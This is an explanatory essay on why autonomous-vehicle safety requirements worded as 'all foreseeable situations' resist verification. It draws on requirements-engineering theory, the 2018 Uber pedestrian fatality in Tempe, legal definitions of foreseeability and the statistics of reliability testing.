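# Why safety requirements covering "all foreseeable situations" are hard to verify, and what specifying the operating context changes

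## Requirements, environments and what verification shows

Safety requirements for self-driving vehicles, delivery robots and other autonomous systems sometimes demand safe behaviour "in all foreseeable situations". Engineers find such requirements hard to verify because the phrase does not specify which situations count, so nobody can tell how much evidence would be enough. Specifying the operating context, meaning the conditions in which the system will work, can remove much of this difficulty, but the requirement then covers only those conditions. This approach draws on an older idea from software engineering that a safety requirement concerns the world, and a machine can meet it only where certain facts about the world hold.

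### The basic terms

People tell an autonomous system what to achieve, and the system works out how. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes such systems as making their own decisions, with limited human intervention, in complex and unpredictable environments. The paper calls a robot in an assembly plant automated rather than autonomous, even if it runs without human help, because its surroundings are controlled and engineers can predict all of its behaviour.

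A requirement states what a system must bring about in the world, in terms that a check could in principle confirm or refute. Verification determines whether a system meets its stated requirements, by proof, testing or simulation. Validation determines whether the stated requirements and context are the right ones, since a system can meet every requirement on the list and still be dangerous if the list is incomplete. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) explain in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, uses the terms slightly differently. There, verification deals with hazardous scenarios that engineers already know about, and validation with those they have yet to find.

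*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2022) describes assuring safety as both ensuring it and demonstrating it. SACE is a method from the University of York, and Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) published its current version in July 2026. The demonstration takes the form of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety claim's assurance burden is the evidence and argument it needs before anyone should accept it.

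A safety claim depends on the environment it is made for. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an airport shuttle that loses its front lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. An analyst cannot tell how dangerous this is without knowing what the shuttle is doing, what it will encounter and whether its route includes junctions or pedestrian crossings. A safety case should also state what lies inside the assured boundary, what is environment and what is out of scope, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). In that paper's example, a company vouches for an AI agent as it has configured it, and treats the underlying model as part of the environment.

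One requirement is enough to show where the difficulty comes from:

> The vehicle shall stop before reaching a pedestrian who steps into its path, in all foreseeable situations.

An engineer can test whether a vehicle stops in time, but the phrase "in all foreseeable situations" makes the requirement hard to verify. A requirement that names no operating context, or describes it only with a phrase like this, is an unqualified requirement. Leahy and colleagues give an example of a requirement that specifies its context: fewer than one accident per million hours of operation "when driven in daylight conditions on major highways".

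### Why a correct machine is not enough

In the 1990s, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out what it takes to meet a requirement, chiefly in their paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). "A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications" (Gunter, Gunter and colleagues, 2000), which they co-wrote, later condensed the account. Zave writes that when it comes to requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

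The account separates statements about how the world is from statements about how people want it to be. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page takes these definitions from the 1997 paper:

- A **requirement**, R, describes the world as the customer would like it to be because of the machine.
- **Domain knowledge**, W, describes the world as it is without the machine, or in spite of it.
- A **specification**, S, describes wanted behaviour that engineers can implement directly in the machine.

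In the example, R is about a person and a vehicle on a road. The software has direct access to neither: it receives camera images and sends brake commands. So S can be no more than something like "when the detector reports a pedestrian within the braking threshold, command full braking within a fifth of a second". Nothing in that sentence is about a vehicle standing still in front of a person. To get from S to R, an engineer needs W:

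W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the statements on its left, taken together, suffice to prove the statement on its right. (Some authors write D for W.)

*A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), uses a level crossing as an example. R is that the gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing, and S is that the controller lowers the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. S does not guarantee R by itself, but it does if W states that the gate comes down within 10 seconds and that trains travel at less than 72 km/h, which is 200 metres per 10 seconds. A train then takes more than 10 seconds to reach the crossing, and the gate is down by that time. A train travelling at 108 km/h would arrive after 6.7 seconds, when the gate may still be moving, even though the software has no bug and the controller has done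 exactly what S prescribes.

### What belongs to W for the pedestrian

The pedestrian requirement rests on a longer list of facts. van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, separates natural laws, which always hold, from hypotheses, which describe the world but may turn out false, and from expectations, which prescribe behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, usually that of people. Sorted that way, part of W looks like this:

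| Statement in W | Kind | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Braking force cannot exceed the grip between tyres and road | Natural law | Nowhere |
| The road offers at least the grip that the stopping-distance calculation uses | Hypothesis | Ice, wet leaves |
| Nothing blocks the camera's view of a person about to step out | Hypothesis | A parked van |
| A person in view produces an image that the detector recognises | Hypothesis | Fog, a small child |
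| A brake command produces braking force without delay | Hypothesis | Overheated brakes |
| The owner replaces worn tyres | Expectation | A neglected vehicle |
| Pedestrians do not step out closer than the stopping distance | Expectation | A child chasing a ball |

All but the top row are environment assumptions in the full sense, because the guarantee depends on them and they may be false. Kang and Shaw (2024) point out in *tl;dr* that if one fails, a collision can follow no matter how thoroughly the control software has been verified against its specification. They cite a National Academies study in which software bugs caused only 3% of software accidents, while misunderstood requirements and usability problems caused the rest. That share may not carry over to systems that learn from data, but it suggests that W deserves at least as much scrutiny as the code.

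Much of W also goes unwritten because it seems obvious. *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* (2023) gives the example of a driving specification that mentions lanes but not lane widths, and so may rest on the unstated assumption that the same behaviour suits every width. Another example is the assumption that road users do not fly.

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested one such assumption, that the pedestrian is visible to the system. They built a small braking system in a driving simulator, with a learned image detector to find pedestrians and conventional control code to brake, and then varied the pedestrians, their clothing and the weather. With the weather held fixed, the detector was fairly reliable for adults but consistently missed children, who look small in the camera image. In moderate fog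 it again missed the children, and it sometimes detected adults late. The experiments were small, with only five runs per type of pedestrian in fog, and were not run on real streets, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all situations. The braking code worked as intended throughout, but the assumption that the detector would recognise a person in front of the camera was false.

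When W and S are not enough to establish R, Godfrey and colleagues list three possible repairs: strengthen S, strengthen W or weaken R. The braking study used all three. The researchers strengthened S by retraining the detector on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians, and collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to zero in ordinary weather. They strengthened W by writing explicit visibility limits into the assumptions, and weakened R by replacing a flat promise to brake with graded guarantees under uncertainty. Strengthening W calls for the most suspicion because it can take as little as one line of text. An engineer can complete the proof by writing "pedestrians are always visible", but this does not make a child in fog any easier to see.

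Verification can show that the machine satisfies S and that W and S together entail R, but not that W is true. Godfrey and colleagues distinguish proving things about a model from proving that the model is correct. The second is an empirical question, settled by observing roads and people. Learned components also make it harder to show that the machine satisfies S, because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels contain a pedestrian. Engineers instead describe a detector by how well it performs on a collection of images, which assumes that the road will resemble the collection.

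### The set that the phrase leaves undefined

Written in logical form, the pedestrian requirement is:

for every situation e in the set E, the system does X in e

or, in symbols, ∀e ∈ E: X(e). Here e is one complete situation, with a particular road surface, light level, vehicle speed and pedestrian. X is "stops before reaching the pedestrian", and E is the set of situations that the promise covers.

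Whether the statement is true depends on E as much as on the vehicle. If E is empty, every vehicle satisfies the statement, including one with no brakes. If E contains every physically possible situation, no vehicle that drives at ordinary speeds can satisfy it, because someone can step out one metre in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Any useful E lies between these extremes. The phrase "all foreseeable situations" doesn't provide a rule that two people could use to agree whether a particular e belongs to E.

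Proving W, S ⊢ R shows that the vehicle stops in every situation where W holds. To show that it meets the requirement, someone must also show that W holds in every situation in E. Suppose E consists of dry, lit roads with a 30 km/h limit and no parking beside the lane. An engineer can measure the grip, look for things that block the view and find out whether people run into the road there. These checks may show that some of W is false. If E is given only as "all foreseeable situations", there is no definite set of situations to check W against, and improving the vehicle does not solve that problem.

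A crash alone is also inconclusive. If the vehicle hits a child in fog, the crash violates the requirement only if that fog belongs to E. Bennaceur and colleagues had to decide for themselves which conditions to include. They count a failure as valid only when it happens under admissible conditions, and treat other failures as spurious. They classify the moderate fog in their experiment as admissible, in contrast to extreme and unrealistic conditions. That seems sensible, but a requirement to avoid collisions with pedestrians doesn't specify which conditions are admissible. Two assessors could therefore agree on the outcome of every test run and still disagree about whether the vehicle meets its requirement.

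A stated operating context supplies the missing definition of E. In driving, this is usually the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a driving automation system is meant to function. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) says that most of the automated vehicles and drones that developers consider deploying depend on a careful ODD to keep the specification manageable. The paper identifies the behaviour of other drivers as a particular problem, because it is difficult to specify what the vehicle should do without assuming some limit on what they might do. If a driver exceeds that limit, the safety of the whole system is in doubt.

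### When there is no operator

Engineers built machines for incompletely described environments long before autonomy, often without serious consequences. Osborne and Hawkins explain that people rely on a human to oversee a traditional system and react safely when something unexpected happens, whereas an autonomous system may have nobody in that position. Its developers therefore need more confidence, before operation begins, that they have understood all the hazardous scenarios, but a complete definition of the context may be intractable in a complex open environment. Hodge and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that without a qualified human to respond to unusual events, developers have to make the case that the system will meet its safety standards by itself, throughout its life, under all anticipated conditions.

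In the formula, the operator was one of the assumptions in W. Kang and Shaw's assumptions for a self-driving car include a driver who is attentive and ready to take over if a sensor fails. This assumption is unusual because it can cover situations that nobody has listed. A driver who sees a mattress slide off a lorry can respond even if nobody anticipated it. Without this assumption, engineers must either add the behaviour each situation requires of the machine to S, or exclude the situation from E so that the machine does not drive there. They can do that deliberately only for situations they can describe.

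Putting the operator's judgement into S is hard. People expect a human decision-maker to do something "reasonable", but Leahy and colleagues note that what is obviously reasonable to a person in a given situation is very difficult to write as a set of requirements.

The argument may overrate the human operator. Drivers look at their phones, and Osborne and Hawkins do not measure how often a human rescues a failing system. I doubt this weakens the argument much, but it does mean that removing the operator need not make a system less safe overall.

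The argument requires only that the human's response did not depend on a list drawn up in advance and that developers could cite that response in the safety case, rightly or wrongly. The assembly-plant robot does without an operator because the plant keeps E small. A driverless vehicle on a public road has no such enclosure, so its developers have to exclude in writing any conditions they want to leave out of E, and then keep the vehicle out of those conditions.

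## What "foreseeable" leaves undecided

The word "foreseeable" narrows the pedestrian requirement less than it appears to. It excludes cases such as a person falling out of an aeroplane onto the road, but it leaves much undecided even about a person crossing a street. A fatal crash in 2018 illustrates this.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. It then classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification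 changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was walking into the vehicle's lane. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was concerned about false alarms, it had designed the software to withhold braking for one second in such emergencies and to rely on the operator in the driver's seat, who had been looking down at her phone.

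The woman was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could extrapolate the path of someone it had steadily classified as a pedestrian, but away from crosswalks it did not include crossing the road among a pedestrian's possible goals.

Yet people crossing outside crosswalks were clearly foreseeable. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving. Uber's test vehicles had travelled the route about 50,000 times. Four signs on the median prohibited crossing, which implies that people were likely to cross there. The NTSB concluded that developers should anticipate people crossing midblock when they test in cities.

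The omission was one of several causes of the crash. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The case still shows that a company can leave a foreseeable situation out of its software's design, even one it trains its staff for.

### What the word does not fix

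"Foreseeable" doesn't specify who must be able to foresee the situation. It might be an engineer on the project, a competent engineer anywhere in the industry, or a resident of Tempe. A resident might have known that the median on North Mill Avenue had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath, while an engineer at the Pittsburgh headquarters of Uber's self-driving division might not have. The part of Uber that trained operators had this knowledge, but the company didn't build it into the software's predictions.

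What counts as foreseeable also depends on the date. Rental electric scooters were rare on American streets in 2016 and common three years later. If the requirement covers what was foreseeable when the vehicle was designed, a vehicle designed in 2016 need not handle them. If it covers what is foreseeable at the time of each trip, a vehicle that met the requirement on release can later fail it without having changed.

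"Foreseeable" also doesn't specify how much effort a developer must put into looking for situations. A year of observation will turn up more of them than an afternoon's discussion. After the crash, at the NTSB's request, the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours on roughly 500 feet of North Mill Avenue with no pavements, although a nearby concert probably raised the numbers. A day's counting would have been a small effort for a company that had already driven the route tens of thousands of times.

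Estimates of probability depend on the evidence used. The same part of the road had no recorded pedestrian injuries or deaths in ten years, so someone working from crash records would have judged the danger slight, while someone working from the pedestrian count or the operators' experience would have judged it differently. The size of the fleet also affects the probability. Suppose a situation has a one-in-a-million chance of arising on each trip. A test fleet that makes 50,000 trips has about a 5% chance of meeting it, while a commercial fleet that makes 10 million trips should expect to meet it about ten times. "Foreseeable" does not specify whether the relevant probability is per trip, per vehicle or per fleet.

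The biggest difficulty may be deciding how much detail to use when describing an event. Everyone can foresee "a pedestrian", but nobody could have foreseen a woman in a dark coat pushing a red bicycle from the median across a street-lit road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, at 9:58 on a Sunday evening. Almost any event is foreseeable when the description is as general as "the vehicle hits something", but adding enough detail makes any event unforeseeable.

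The useful level of detail is the one that captures whatever changes the vehicle's behaviour. For Uber's software, "a pedestrian" was too coarse, because the presence of a crosswalk affected its predictions and the bicycle may have affected its classification. The colour of the coat may also have mattered, but nobody can tell without knowing how the software works. In the University of York's *Bounding the open context. Specifying safety requirements for automated driving* (2020), Simon Burton of the engineering company Bosch warns that developers can end up with endlessly detailed catalogues of driving conditions that still miss the properties, or combinations of properties, that affect safety.

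### What laws and standards tie foresight to

Lawyers and standards committees have used "foreseeable" for decades, usually in the phrase "reasonably foreseeable". They make the term workable by tying it to something more definite, but they do not all choose the same thing.

| Field | What someone must foresee | What foresight is tied to |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Risks of harm from a product | Knowledge and alternative designs available at the time |
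| ISO 12100 (machinery) | Misuse of a machine | The designer's intention and predictable human behaviour |
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Misuse of a driving function | The intention of the manufacturer or service provider |
| EU AI Act, Article 3 | Misuse of an AI system | The provider's own documents, and the behaviour of people and other systems |

Product liability law decides who pays when a defective product injures someone. American courts often consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. European law gives producers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. These rules are more specific than the others about the date used to judge what was foreseeable, and courts work out the remaining details case by case.

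ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. A typical case is a worker who reaches past a guard to clear a jam. Designers can identify such misuse fairly easily for a factory machine, because a limited number of people do a limited number of things with it.

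ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) also defines misuse by intention, as use that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. The definition excludes deliberate alterations to the system and use intended to cause harm. One example of misuse is a driver switching on a motorway function in town, where the vehicle fails to react to a stop sign. Another is a driver falling asleep while responsible for supervising the vehicle.

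A pedestrian, however, is not using the vehicle, and the manufacturer has no intended way for pedestrians to cross the road. ISO 21448 deals with such cases mainly through a different term, "insufficiency of specification", which means a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour under certain conditions. The standard gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out, so the system cannot process it properly. Uber's omission of jaywalkers fits this description well. Engineers can use the term to name a gap they have found, but not to determine whether any others remain. How much risk may remain depends on the standard's definition of unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".

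The EU's AI Act relies more heavily on documents. The text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. People who disagree about an intended purpose can therefore look it up. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose which may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". This narrows the possible causes of misuse, but the definition repeats "reasonably foreseeable" without explaining it.

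Elsewhere in the same article, the Act uses "foreseen", which is much easier to check than "foreseeable". A change to a system counts as a substantial modification only if, among other conditions, the provider had not "foreseen or planned" it in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. What the provider foresaw can be checked against records, but deciding what it could have foreseen requires judgement.

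Forbidding a use in writing can show that the provider foresaw it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its AI assistant, and someone at a customer's firm uses it to screen CVs anyway. The firm would then have changed the system's purpose and might take on the legal duties of a provider of a high-risk system. But the ban would also show that Microsoft had thought of this use, so Microsoft could hardly call it unforeseeable. Similarly, the signs that made it illegal to cross at that spot on North Mill Avenue were evidence that people might cross there.

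None of these definitions specifies how detailed the description of a situation must be. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, is unusual in including a calculation for "foreseeable". The AI Act also uses "reasonably foreseeable" to define the systemic risks of general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose from which to work out what is foreseeable.

### Whether anyone could write the whole list

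Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* that nobody can complete a list of situations for an open context, meaning an unstructured public environment that keeps changing. By their argument, adding jaywalkers and people pushing bicycles after the Tempe crash would still leave the list incomplete. They analyse a system in terms of its purpose, its context and its realisation, which is the system as built. In their example, the purpose is autonomous driving on a motorway and the context is German motorways in the daytime.

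They argue that nobody can write down any of these completely, and that each depends on the other two:

- The parts of the context that matter depend on the realisation. Metal structures beside the road may matter to a vehicle with radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant unless the vehicle has a sensor that responds to it.
- The purpose depends on the context. People can often say what a vehicle should do in a particular setting, but they cannot list every setting, so they describe the purpose in general terms that leave room for interpretation.
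- The behaviour of the realisation depends on what it encounters, because it emerges from the way its many components interact with one another and with their surroundings.

The Tempe crash fits this account. The crosswalk mattered because of how Uber's software assigned goals to pedestrians. It would have mattered much less in a vehicle that predicted paths only from movement. Nobody could have listed the relevant pedestrian situations without knowing the design, and each change to the design could change the list.

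Poddey and colleagues also imagine an all-knowing observer who could classify every combination of purpose, context and realisation as perfectly safe or not. Engineers could then check their combination against the boundary between the two, and validation would become verification. They argue that nobody could find this boundary in reality, and that it would be too complex to manage even if somebody did.

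It is less clear how much of this is due to logic and how much to limited time and money. Poddey and colleagues describe identifying all the relevant settings as "non-trivial or rather impossible", but a non-trivial task may still be possible.

A single rule can cover infinitely many situations, so their number is not in itself a logical obstacle. For example, the rule "any person on the carriageway within 100 metres of the vehicle" covers infinitely many combinations of position, speed and clothing. Engineers cannot list all the situations that satisfy it, but they can decide whether a given situation does, which is what the set E from the pedestrian requirement needs.

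Mutual dependence is not a logical obstacle either. At the level crossing discussed earlier, the distance at which the controller must lower the gate depends on the speed of the trains and the time the gate takes to close. Engineers set these values together and revise them if faster trains are introduced. In an open context, they have to make many more such revisions, which adds a lot of work.

A requirement also doesn't need the whole boundary in the thought experiment, which separates everything that would be safe from everything that would not. A developer can choose a smaller, simpler region, such as certain roads in daylight, and make a promise only about that region. Burton recommends starting with a restricted set of scenarios that developers can handle with high confidence, then widening it as experience accumulates. The developer may still have overlooked something inside the region,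 but an assessor can tell which situations the promise covers.

Extra effort cannot prove that the list includes every condition that affects the vehicle's safety. Such a proof would have to cover the world after release, which observations made so far cannot do. Poddey and colleagues conclude that developers must keep checking their assumptions once the system is in use. The same limit applies to bridges and kettles, so it cannot fully explain why autonomous vehicles are harder to verify. Unlisted conditions also turn up far more often on a public road, and a driverless vehicle has nobody on board to deal with them.

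Human expectations set another limit, which is not only a practical one. Poddey and colleagues distinguish the intended purpose, which somebody has stated explicitly, from the aimed purpose, which is what people expect. People may not yet have a definite expectation for a setting that nobody has considered. An engineer trying to record that expectation then has to help form it.

Uber's omission falls on the practical side. By September 2018 it had software that treated crossing midblock as a possible goal and kept an object's earlier positions when its category changed. According to Uber's own simulation of the crash, reported by the NTSB, the new software would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber already knew about this crash, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next surprise, but it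 does suggest that engineers could repair this gap within six months.

Testing may not expose such a gap beforehand. Poddey and colleagues point out that engineers usually base their tests on the same assumptions about the world as their design. A team that assumes pedestrians appear only on crosswalks will tend to test only for pedestrians on crosswalks, and when the vehicle passes those tests, the assumption seems confirmed. Later design work based only on that assumption cannot account for pedestrians elsewhere, so engineers have to return to the step at which they left them out.

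### The case for leaving the wording open

The best argument for open wording is that a closed list gives developers a reason to leave situations out. Uber restricted its testing around Tempe to routes it had mapped, at up to 45 mph, on urban and rural roads other than highways, and not in heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within all of these limits, and none of the limits the NTSB describes concerns where people might cross. If compliance meant satisfying a closed list, a developer who left jaywalkers off the list would break no rule if its vehicle hit a jaywalker.

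An open duty removes that advantage. It also leaves foresight to the developer, who knows what the sensors tend to miss and has the records of earlier trips. Regulators rarely have that information, and pedestrians never do. Arizona places an open duty on drivers, who must "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway". This protects people who cross illegally, even though another provision requires them to give way to vehicles. Legislators did not have to anticipate a specific case, such as a woman pushing a bicycle, for the duty to cover it.

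This works reasonably well as a standard of liability after harm. A court has to decide only whether a single situation, with a known time, place and victim, was foreseeable. It can hear experts and work out during the case how much effort the developer owed. It never needs a description of the whole set E. Open wording still causes problems here. The victim's lawyers will describe "a pedestrian crossing a city street", while the manufacturer's lawyers will describe the same event as somebody in dark clothes pushing a bicycle across traffic at night. People who know the outcome also tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

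Before deployment, an assessor has to decide whether a vehicle meets the requirement in every foreseeable situation. This open wording gives good grounds for rejecting a vehicle, since one neglected situation is enough. If somebody had asked in February 2018 how Uber's software handled jaywalkers, the answer would have been a reason to stop and fix it. But the wording sets no point at which the assessor can accept a vehicle, because failing to think of another foreseeable situation does not show that there isn't one.

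Nobody in Arizona's government had to ask that question, because the state did not require companies to apply for permission before testing with an operator on board. The duty of due care therefore did not lead to any examination of the vehicle beforehand. The NTSB criticised the lack of an approval process. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate the application before granting a permit.

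A regulator can keep the benefits of an open-ended duty by applying it to the developer's choice of operating context. The developer states where and when the vehicle will drive, and the assessor tests the vehicle against that statement. The developer remains responsible for whatever the statement leaves out. A company could leave jaywalkers out of its statement only if it kept its vehicles off streets where people jaywalk. Uber would have had to make its software handle jaywalkers, show that its operators would reliably do so, or stay off North Mill Avenue.

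## Why testing cannot settle an unbounded requirement

An assessor who can't determine exactly which situations are "foreseeable" might try to test the vehicle in so many situations that the boundary hardly matters.

Suppose an engineer describes each situation by fifteen attributes, such as rainfall, light level, road surface and the pedestrian's height, and allows each attribute five values. That gives 5¹⁵, or about 30.5 billion, combinations. Simulating each one for one second would take one computer about 967 years. A sixteenth attribute would raise this to more than 4,800 years.

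The simulations can run in parallel, so ten thousand computers could get through every combination of the fifteen attributes in about five weeks. Engineers can also run a chosen share of the combinations and report the coverage. But one second is too short to simulate a child running out from behind a van, and each combination stands for a range of real situations. "Moderate fog", for example, covers many densities, and a detector may fail at only some of them.

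The engineer can count the combinations only because someone fixed the attributes and their values. The set of "all foreseeable situations" has no fixed attributes, so its members cannot be counted. A developer who has run a billion simulations therefore cannot say what fraction of those situations they represent, or whether that fraction is large enough to be useful.

### How far a vehicle must drive without failing

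A developer can avoid the need for a count by sampling, which means driving the vehicle in ordinary traffic and estimating how often it fails. But the pedestrian requirement is that the vehicle stop in every situation in E, and a sample can only show, with some level of confidence, that failures are rarer than some rate F. No number of successful tests proves the requirement unless the tests cover all of E.

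The distance needed for a claim about a rate follows from a short calculation. Suppose the vehicle fails with probability F in each mile, independently of every other mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn) when F is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below F, the developer must drive far enough that a vehicle with a rate of F or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. For any confidence level C, this means setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C, which gives:

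n = −ln(1 − C) / F

At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the developer needs about 3/F miles without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives a required distance of about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

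This is the most favourable case, because a single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and a death can easily happen even if the vehicle is as safe as its developer believes. Showing that the vehicle is better than human drivers takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if its true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the developer would have to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the vehicle matches the human rate of reported injuries.

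*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that mileage estimates of this kind use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters for vehicles that are much safer than human drivers. With a 50% improvement, the formula gives a distance over which fewer than three deaths are expected, so that distance is unreliable. The objection matters little for the 5 billion miles, because about 43 deaths are expected over that distance and the approximation works reasonably well above about 30. It doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the binomial distribution.

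A requirement that specifies its context and a maximum accident rate needs a finite amount of testing. Showing that a system has fewer than one accident per million hours, in daylight on major highways, takes about 3 million accident-free hours. As Leahy and colleagues point out, though, collecting that much real-world data means running an unverified system on public roads for a long time. The unqualified pedestrian requirement doesn't state a rate. Read literally, it requires a rate of zero, and the number of accident-free hours needed to show a rate below F, about 3/F, grows without limit as F approaches zero.

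### Rates too low to test

Aviation engineers met this problem long before developers of self-driving cars did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years on average for a single failure, which would give them only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

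Road deaths are much easier to study. At 25 mph, the rate Kalra and Paddock used equals about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, some 2,700 times the failure rate in the aircraft example. A large taxi fleet can therefore collect useful evidence about deaths within a few years, but no aircraft manufacturer can do so for its flight software.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about a related aviation target, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They defend the target as reasonable because a system that just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. But the fleet would fly only about 10⁸ hours in that time. By the formula above, 30 years without a failure would support a claim of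 no better than 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 30 times the target.

Testing can still take too long when engineers repair faults and extrapolate the improvement, using statistical methods called reliability growth models. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 over the first six bug removals. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

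Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that becoming confident it hasn't means running the repaired software for a long time. This is a problem for self-driving vehicles because their developers update the software often, and miles driven by an old version count as evidence for a new one only if somebody can argue that the update did no harm.

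Simulation helps to some extent. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that normally receives one input a day could be tested against the aircraft target in about 1.3 years if testers fed it ten inputs a second. Speeding up inputs helps much less with flight controls and with the cameras and software of a self-driving car, which already receive ten or more inputs a second in normal use. Computers have become far faster since that calculation, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that much longer simulated tests are now feasible. They argue that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the check that marks each result as right or wrong is correct. For the pedestrian requirement, tests with a billion simulated children are useful evidence only if the vehicle's detector responds to them as it would to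 real children.

How low a failure rate testers can establish depends on the system, the time they have and any other evidence about how the system works. Neither pair of researchers showed that testing is useless below some fixed rate, although Littlewood and Strigini complain that other people have attributed such a limit to them, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that even all the available kinds of evidence combined would fall well short of what the most demanding systems require, and in 2011 they still considered this valid.

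### Every rate belongs to an operational profile

Even a failure rate that testers can measure applies only to a particular mix of conditions. A system's operational profile is the relative frequency with which it meets different conditions in use. If a vehicle drives a share pᵢ of its miles under condition i and fails at rate Fᵢ under that condition, its overall failure rate is the sum of pᵢ × Fᵢ over all conditions.

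A hypothetical vehicle fails 10⁻⁷ times per mile in clear weather and 10⁻⁵ times per mile in heavy rain. Its developer tests it in a dry city, where 1% of miles are driven in heavy rain, and then launches it in a wet city, where 20% are.

| Share of miles in heavy rain | Failures per mile from clear weather | Failures per mile from rain | Overall failures per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
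| 20% | 0.80 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The unchanged vehicle fails about ten times as often in the second city. The test result was correct only for the dry city.

A developer who had recorded rain separately could have predicted this by putting the new shares into the sum. That requires a good estimate for rain, and good estimates for uncommon conditions take many miles of driving. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ in heavy rain takes about 300,000 failure-free miles in that condition. A vehicle that encounters heavy rain only during ordinary driving in the dry city has to cover 30 million miles to collect them. Developers can shorten this by seeking out rain, but only if they already suspect that rain matters.

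The unqualified requirement doesn't specify the share of each kind of weather. Even in this simple world with two kinds, the failure rate "in all foreseeable situations" could be anything from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, depending on how much rain the reader assumes. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concludes more generally that no system can be dependable under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability must be explicit.

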